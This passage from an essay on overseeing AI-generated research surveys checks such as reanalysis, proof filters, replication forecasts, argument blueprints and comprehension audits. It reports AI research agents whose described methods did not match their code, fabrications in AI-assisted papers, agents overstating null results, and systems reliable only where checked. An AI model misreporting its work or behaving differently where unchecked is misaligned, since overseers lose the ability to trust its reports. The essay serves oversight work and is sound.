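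Whoever sets up the agents can also change the share of analyses that support a claim. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were openly encouraged to look for support. The encouraged agents supported the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The auditing model rejected 57% of the encouraged agents' analyses and 23% of those by agents with neutral instructions, but a shift remained among the analyses that passed. Just telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. An overseer should therefore fix neutral instructions and the choice of models before the first run, and look at every result.

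A team could instead list all the reasonable choices and run every combination, but the list will probably be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) found that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from the AI analysts' work did not fit the categories prepared for them, and that one such decision changed a conclusion.

If the estimates agree, the claim does not depend on one arbitrary choice. They may still all be wrong, because every analysis uses the same data and can omit the same variable. Disagreement is often more useful, because when competent analyses of a dataset reach opposite conclusions, the overseer knows that the data cannot settle the question and that a confident report based on them is overstated.

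### Formal proofs, and a filter for informal ones

A proof in a language such as Lean gives the strongest assurance of any fallback check, provided that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Formalising and checking a proof can take relatively little time for a company with enough computing power. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise and check it. However, a proof about an algorithm or a physical model cannot show that its assumptions hold in the real world.

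Many proofs exist only in ordinary mathematical prose, and experts have time to read only a fraction of those that AI systems produce. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a filter meant to remove bad proofs before an expert sees them. A language model examines the whole proof, then its parts, and lists possible errors. The same kind of model then judges each alleged error repeatedly, and OSVerify rejects the proof if any single error is judged serious often enough. Separating these steps helps because assessing a specific objection is easier than finding one.

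Nie and colleagues tested the filter on attempts at the First Proof problems. They set the filter's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of valid proofs. It then rejected 58% of invalid proofs, compared with 36% for a simple vote among repeated judgements by the same model.

How much work this saves depends on how rare valid proofs are. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects and f the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects, then

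Expert reviews per valid proof found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(p(1 − f))

If 5% of the proofs are valid, an expert with no filter reads 20 proofs for each valid one. The vote reduces this to about 14, and OSVerify reduces it to about 9, less than half the original number. Nearly 90% of the proofs that pass OSVerify are still invalid, so a pass can help an expert decide which proofs to read first but is not enough to accept a proof.

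These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring. However, they deliberately used weak models in this test. With frontier models, the filter found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, the filter found an error that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases do not show how many errors the filter missed.

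### How many errors reviewers find

Ordinary peer review misses most of the errors in a paper. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average the reviewers found fewer than three per paper, and training them made little difference.

AI reviewers did worse on a comparable task in 2025. The SPOT benchmark contains 83 published papers with known errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of its objections matched a known error. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the figures are mainly a reason to test a new AI reviewer before relying on it.

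Reviewers miss some errors because of what they are given to read. Chen and colleagues looked at AI reviews of conference papers in which *FABSCORE* had found fabrications. The reviews raised concerns about only 13.8% of them. Most of the reviews that caught something noticed a contradiction within the text, and hardly any noticed a mismatch with the code. An overseer can partly fix this by giving the reviewer the code and the logs.

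Adding more AI critics does not reliably help. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested systems in which language models propose claims, criticise them and try to refute them. It measured the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o began answering "uncertain" so often that the rate was undefined in many conditions. GPT-5.4 instead accepted nearly everything, with a false discovery rate of 75%. Having models repeatedly refine their own answers raised the rate for all five models in the study. Before trusting such a system, an overseer should test it on claims with known answers and count how often it gives no verdict.

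Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who knew the question unusually well. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

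The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect and presented this as a substantive result. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made a second attempt at one of the questions and failed in much the same way.

Ordinary AI review gave a useful warning in this case. The agents requested dozens of reviews of their drafts, and none recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An overseer should therefore ask to see a paper's review history as well as its final version.

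The human verdicts have limits too. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They reviewed only two papers, and newer models have appeared since. Still, reviewers who have spent months on a question are likely to see more than ordinary conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Using reviewers who already know the answer removes some of this noise, but each review takes days and few questions have such reviewers.

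### Forecasting whether a finding would replicate

If nobody can repeat an experiment in time, the overseer can ask people to predict what would happen if someone did. In a prediction market, for example, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if the replication succeeds. A price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance of success.

Such forecasts are better than guessing, at least in the social sciences. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four projects in which researchers had bet on whether 103 findings would replicate, before other teams tried to replicate them. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets had given the actual result more than a 50% chance for 73% of the 103. Simple surveys of the same researchers were nearly as informative. In 2019 Adam Altmejd and colleagues reported that a statistical model using features such as sample size and effect size was right about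 70% of the time. In a preregistered test on new replications, it was right 71% of the time.

A forecast with this accuracy is much weaker evidence than a new experiment. If a market is right 73% of the time whether or not the claim is true, a favourable forecast multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. In Colquhoun's example, that raises a claim's chance of being true from 10% to 23%, compared with 64% for a claim that passes his test.

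Experts whose predictions are accurate in one field may not be matched by experts in another. In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked cancer researchers about the first experiments in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. The researchers gave the replications an average 75% chance of reaching statistical significance, but none of the five with results at the time did. Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate. Five studies are too few to estimate how often specialists are right, but they show that a group of specialists can be confident and wrong.

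Forecasts of AI-generated findings may also need separate testing, because these figures all concern research by people. Part of the forecasters' skill may come from recognising familiar warning signs, such as a small sample with a barely significant result, and an AI agent could learn to produce papers without those signs.

### Making the argument easier to inspect

These checks take longer when a reader has to work out what a paper is arguing. In the structured record that Ma calls a blueprint, the author lists the claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions separately and marks which of them support, expand or contradict one another. A blueprint for the vitamin D study would link the claim that vitamin D reduces depression to the survey data and to the assumption that nothing else, such as time spent outdoors, affects both vitamin D and depression. A reviewer could go straight to that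 assumption, which a paper might mention only in its final paragraph, if at all.

The author does the extra work once, and it saves time for every careful reader. To use invented numbers, a blueprint that takes eight hours to make and saves each such reader two hours makes up for the author's time after four readers. The saving will be smaller where experts disagree about how to break up an argument. Ma has built only a prototype and presents blueprints as an aid to inspection. A blueprint does not certify an argument, because its author can link a claim to evidence that does not support it or leave out the most important assumption.

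Blueprints could be especially helpful when an overseer combines many studies. The overseer could search the blueprints for an assumption that several claims share, to avoid counting correlated evidence as independent. This works only if the authors recognised the assumption and described it in similar terms.

A clear record does not guarantee that any person understands the research. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic or field and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had written so many notes, proofs and draft papers that the two researchers estimate a full review would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Scientific publishing assumes that an author has checked a paper before a reviewer sees it, but much of this output had not been checked by any author.

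*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes independent audits of whether people at AI companies understand the research they are responsible for. An auditor selects a piece of research, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and studies its code, results and history. The people responsible then explain the work without help from AI in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They must show a thorough understanding of the design, code and process, and be familiar with the findings and analysis. Different people may answer different questions, and nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field currently understands.

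The auditor can pass the work, pass it with conditions, or fail it. After a failure, the company must stop developing that work and pause any release that depends on it until the people responsible have fixed the gap. The whole unit would lose its permission to release anything after repeated failures. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to judge what people understood when they approved the work, since a team could otherwise study the work just before the audit meeting.

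Like the blueprint, the comprehension audit has no measured accuracy, but Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits would reveal a widespread problem. If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The audits would require much more than the meetings themselves, because the auditors would need expert knowledge and months of access to the company.

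Passing the audit shows that someone understands the research, but the research may still be wrong. Physicists understood the aether theory very well, and it was wrong. The audit is most valuable as support for other checks, because a person who understands an experiment can recognise a strange result or an unsuitable endpoint, while a person who only approved an agent's summary probably cannot.

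### What a good record on testable claims shows

A research system may produce hundreds of claims that an overseer can test this week and a few that nobody can test before a decision is due. Can success on the testable claims justify trust in the others?

A system's record on testable claims is arguably evidence about its claims that cannot be tested in time, because the same model, instructions and tools produce both. Many causes of false claims, such as careless code or reporting only the best of many attempts, do not depend on how soon an outcome arrives. If a system's testable claims nearly always hold up, it probably has fewer of these faults, which should raise our confidence in its other work.

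But the testable claims are an unrepresentative sample. They tend to have clear endpoints and quick feedback, so the system can correct its mistakes before reporting. Developers can also train a system directly on such tasks. Claims without quick outcomes depend more on choosing a sensible question, judging weak evidence and knowing when to abandon an idea. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked these skills, even though their engineering worked.

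A system may also become reliable only where people check it. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, DeepScientist's scores reproduced in 11 of 12 papers, but only a third of its method sections matched its code. This can happen without deception, because working towards a score puts much more pressure on a system to get the score right than to describe its method accurately.

Suppose quick tests have found that 5% of a system's quick claims are false. The overseer thinks there is a 60% chance that its slow claims are equally reliable, and a 40% chance that 40% of them are false. The expected error rate for a slow claim is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%, or 19%. Even if the system improved until all its quick claims were true, this rate would fall only to 16%, because quick tests don't measure whether slow claims are as reliable as quick ones.

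The overseer can check whether slow claims are as reliable as quick ones by testing a random few of the slow ones. The overseer can learn more about slow claims from ten such tests than from a thousand tests of quick claims. If the overseer eventually tests ten and all are true, the chance that the slow claims are as reliable as the quick ones rises from 60% to over 99%, and the expected error rate falls to about 5%. If three of the ten are false, that chance drops to 7%. The calculation assumes that there are only two possibilities and that the tests make no mistakes, so the real change would be smaller.

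The system should freeze a prediction for every slow claim when it makes the claim, which takes little work and lets the overseer choose at random later which ones to test. A prediction market could then pay out on the tested claims and refund traders on the rest.

This remedy is only partial, because the results arrive too late for the first decisions and help with later ones only if the system has not changed too much. It also cannot cover claims that are unsafe to test or have no outcome. A good record on slow claims is more relevant evidence about such claims than a good record on quick ones, but the overseer still has to argue that the slow claims are similar enough to them.

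### Matching the check to the obstacle

The best choice of checks depends on why a prospective test is unavailable. The table gives a starting point.

| Obstacle | Checks to try first | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The test costs too much | Trace the numbers, reanalyse the data, then ask for replication forecasts | Whether the result appears in new data |
| The outcome comes too late | The same checks, with a frozen prediction and later tests of a random few claims | Whether conditions will change before the outcome |
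| The test would be unsafe | Expert review of a blueprint, a comprehension audit, and formal proof of any part that allows it | What happens in the situation that nobody can safely create |
| No outcome exists | Expert review of a blueprint, with reanalysis or formal proof where the argument rests on data or deduction | Whether the remaining premises are true or acceptable |

When testing every claim would be too expensive, the checks are most useful for choosing which ones to test. The overseer can drop claims whose numbers do not reproduce or whose conclusion changes with each reanalysis, then spend the testing budget on the important claims that remain uncertain. If the only obstacle is that the outcome takes a long time to arrive, the overseer may be able to act provisionally and reverse the decision if the result contradicts it.

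Claims that are too dangerous to test call for more caution, because accepting a false one could cause the same harm that ruled out the test. Since reviewers miss many errors, the overseer should pay people who did not work on the research, and who expect it to be wrong, to attack the assumption that the most evidence depends on. Even if the claim survives, the overseer should still limit what the system can do.

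When there is no outcome to check, reviewers can at least separate the parts of a disagreement. In the earlier example of an AI system that lies to patients for their own good, two opponents could learn from a blueprint that they agree on the medical facts and differ only on how much a patient's objection should count.
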